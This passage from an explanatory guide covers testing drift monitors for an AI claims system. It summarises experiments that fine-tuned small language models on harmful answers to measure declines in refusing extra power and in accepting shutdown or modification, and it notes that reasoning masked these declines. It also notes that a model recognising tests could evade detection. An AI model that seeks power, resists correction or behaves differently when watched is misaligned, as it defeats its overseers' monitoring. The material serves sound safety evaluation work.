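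Most of the 243 findings that the system would have passed to people came from a fault in the test, which the paper explains in a footnote. A monitor that compared the number of documents expected with the number processed raised 220 of them, one in every run, because the test software had counted ten hidden files created by the Mac operating system as documents. The agent had processed all ten real documents, although elsewhere the paper describes the same findings as documents lost between two stages of the agent.

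The claims office should check the path from decision to count before measuring detection. If the log recorded every outcome as "processed", for example, no amount of injected drift would change the chart. Tracing one marked denial along that path would reveal this, and the office should do so before running the first of 300 replays.

### Graded doses and a hidden shift

Kaplan tested a different instrument, a set of questions that resembles a frozen case set and measures whether a language model's tendencies have changed. His test is a useful example because he first measured the instrument's errors on unchanged models and then created changes of known size.

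The questions fell into three groups. The first had 30 questions in six wordings each and tested whether a model declines to gain more resources or influence than its task requires. The second, of the same size, tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The third consisted of 35 harmful requests that a model should refuse. A separate language model classified the answers. To create drift, Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that were subtly harmful. In the main comparisons, the reference was a model fine-tuned on correct answers only, because fine-tuning can itself change behaviour.

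#### Resolution

For the null test, each version of a model answered every question twice. On the questions about self-interest, the two sets of results typically differed by about three percentage points, although nothing had changed. In 2 of 40 such comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, the number expected by chance.

The smallest change that the test had an 80% chance of detecting depended on the model. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, it gave the desired answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, and the test could detect a change of about 3 points. Without reasoning, it gave the desired answer about 85% of the time, and the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, did so about 63% of the time. Results nearer to 50% vary more by chance, so the smallest detectable change in these two cases was 6.5 to 11 points. For the smaller group of harmful requests, it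 was 11 to 23 points. Kaplan calculates that detecting a 5-point change in the more variable models would take 50 to 140 questions.

#### Why an overall score missed the change

In a preliminary run, Kaplan used 47 questions on seven tendencies to compare a version of Qwen fine-tuned only on harmful answers with the unmodified model. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4, so it gave no clear evidence of a change. But the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points, and the score for accepting oversight fell by about 16, although the second result was borderline.

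If the seven tendencies counted equally, falls of 18 and 16 points would lower the overall score by only about 5 points, which this run was too small to detect. The home-care drift is hard to see in the office's total denial rate for the same reason. The two largest of seven measured changes tend to be overestimates, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiments. On these, self-interest scores fell by 12 points, a smaller drop than before but clearly different from zero.

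#### How reasoning hid the change

The table shows how far Qwen's score on the self-interest questions fell at each dose, in percentage points.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

An experiment with only two doses, 0% and 100%, would have shown a clear fall in both columns and suggested that the test worked with either setting. The doses in between showed that the test could miss a change of 30 points when reasoning was on.

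In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, just 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning reduced the fall from 21 points to 5, even though most of the reasoning had not finished by then. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or a repeated sentence, the fall was about 15 points, compared with 23 points without any text in that run. The effect of this filler was less certain than that of reasoning.

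He offers three explanations. The training answers contained no reasoning, so training may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training take effect. And with reasoning on, the score starts so near the top that small differences are hard to see, though this can't account for 30 points. The model reasoned its way to a bad answer and then gave a good one in fewer than 2% of replies, so that doesn't seem to explain the difference.

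The results come from two small models and mostly from a single training run at each dose. The runs with reasoning on used different servers from the comparison model, and server differences alone could move a score by up to 3 points. Two AI graders rated how much the questions looked like a test at 6 out of 7 on average, so a model that recognised tests and behaved differently in them could escape detection. Kaplan found no relation between how test-like a question looked and how much the answers changed, but he did not study a model that deliberately hides a change.

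### The objection that the test is circular

One criticism of injected drift is that it looks exactly like what the detector was built to find. The replay adds home-care denials, which are what the home-care rule counts. The detection rates for the sudden step can be calculated from the binomial distribution before the test is run. A pass therefore confirms that the software agrees with the arithmetic, but it is little evidence that the detector would catch drift that takes another form.

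Suppose the system begins to leave 20 borderline home-care claims a day undecided. The log records only decisions, so these claims don't appear in it, and 480 claims with 40 denials look almost normal. None of the six shapes covers this case, because they all start from outcomes the office already counts.

The problem is common in tests that inject faults. Rahal, Ahmed and Samuelsson (2023), in *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework*, based their faults on what they knew about the data and applied them one at a time. This makes it easy to see which fault caused which effect, but it leaves out combinations of faults and any fault that nobody had thought of.

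The office can reduce the circularity in three ways, none of which removes it.

#### Past incidents

The office can test its rules by replaying real incidents, its own or another organization's, because nobody designed their patterns for the test. For example, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing rose from 1.4% to 12.6% between 2019 and 2022, an average of about 0.07 percentage points a week. Replaying an increase that gradual would severely test any rule with a moving baseline.

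The office knows only about past incidents that someone noticed, so testing the rules against them will not cover a kind of drift that every monitor has missed. There are also few past incidents, and the office may already have used them to choose its thresholds, in which case they test very little.

#### Deviations designed by someone else

The office could ask people who have not seen the rules to design the changes. In a copy of the log, they could alter the treatment of up to 20 home-care claims a day, trying to harm as many claimants as possible without triggering an alarm. Someone from the appeals desk might think of the undecided claims, because people phone to ask about them.

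Colleagues often share the same assumptions, though, so an outside auditor or a claimants' organisation might produce less predictable ideas. The designers may also propose changes that no real fault would cause. The office can ask engineers which changes are possible, but it should ask before checking whether the monitor detected them.

#### Withheld scenarios

The person who tunes the monitor should not see all the scenarios. A colleague can keep some back until the thresholds are final, then run them once. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) did not let anyone use the test data to build or adjust a monitor. They tried three monitors on 79 sets of images with problems such as unfamiliar objects, camera noise and deliberate manipulation. Overall, the monitors were no more accurate than one that raised alarms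 at random. These monitors and image classifiers are now old, but the result is a warning about how much performance can depend on seeing the test in advance.

Separate random numbers, like those in *What Changed?*, protect less well. They prevent a threshold from fitting the chance features of one set of simulated days, but the shape of the drift stays the same. A withheld scenario should have a different shape, for example by affecting only one district or by producing equal numbers of wrong approvals and wrong denials.

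A scenario can serve this purpose only once. If the monitor misses the undecided claims and the office adds a rule for claims older than three days, that scenario becomes an ordinary check that the rule works, and someone has to invent a new scenario. The list of missed scenarios, including those the office decided not to fix, is probably more useful to managers than the overall detection rate, because managers can see from it which claimants could be harmed without an alarm.

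### When to repeat the tests

Every change to the system makes earlier test results a little less relevant. According to Google's *Testing for Reliability*, good test coverage lets a team make more changes before reliability falls below an acceptable level. If the team makes changes too quickly, it may have to pause changes until enough new monitoring data accumulates.

For the claims office, different changes call for different tests:

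| After this change | Repeat |
|---|---|
| New monitoring code or a new log format | Unit tests and marked test cases |
| New threshold or baseline | Replay, including null runs |
| New model, instructions or reasoning setting | Marked test cases, and a replay once there are enough new decisions |
| New case categories, or a new model that assigns them | Unit tests and replay, especially with relabelled claims |
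| New recipient, deputy or contact details | Drill |
| A real drift that no rule detected | Replay of that incident, before and after changing the rule |

The tests also need a schedule, because some changes happen without anyone at the office knowing. A provider may update a rented model under the same name, or a deputy may change phone numbers. The unit tests can run automatically every night and a handful of marked claims every day. A quarterly replay and two drills a year would be a reasonable start, with at least one drill held while the usual recipient is on leave.
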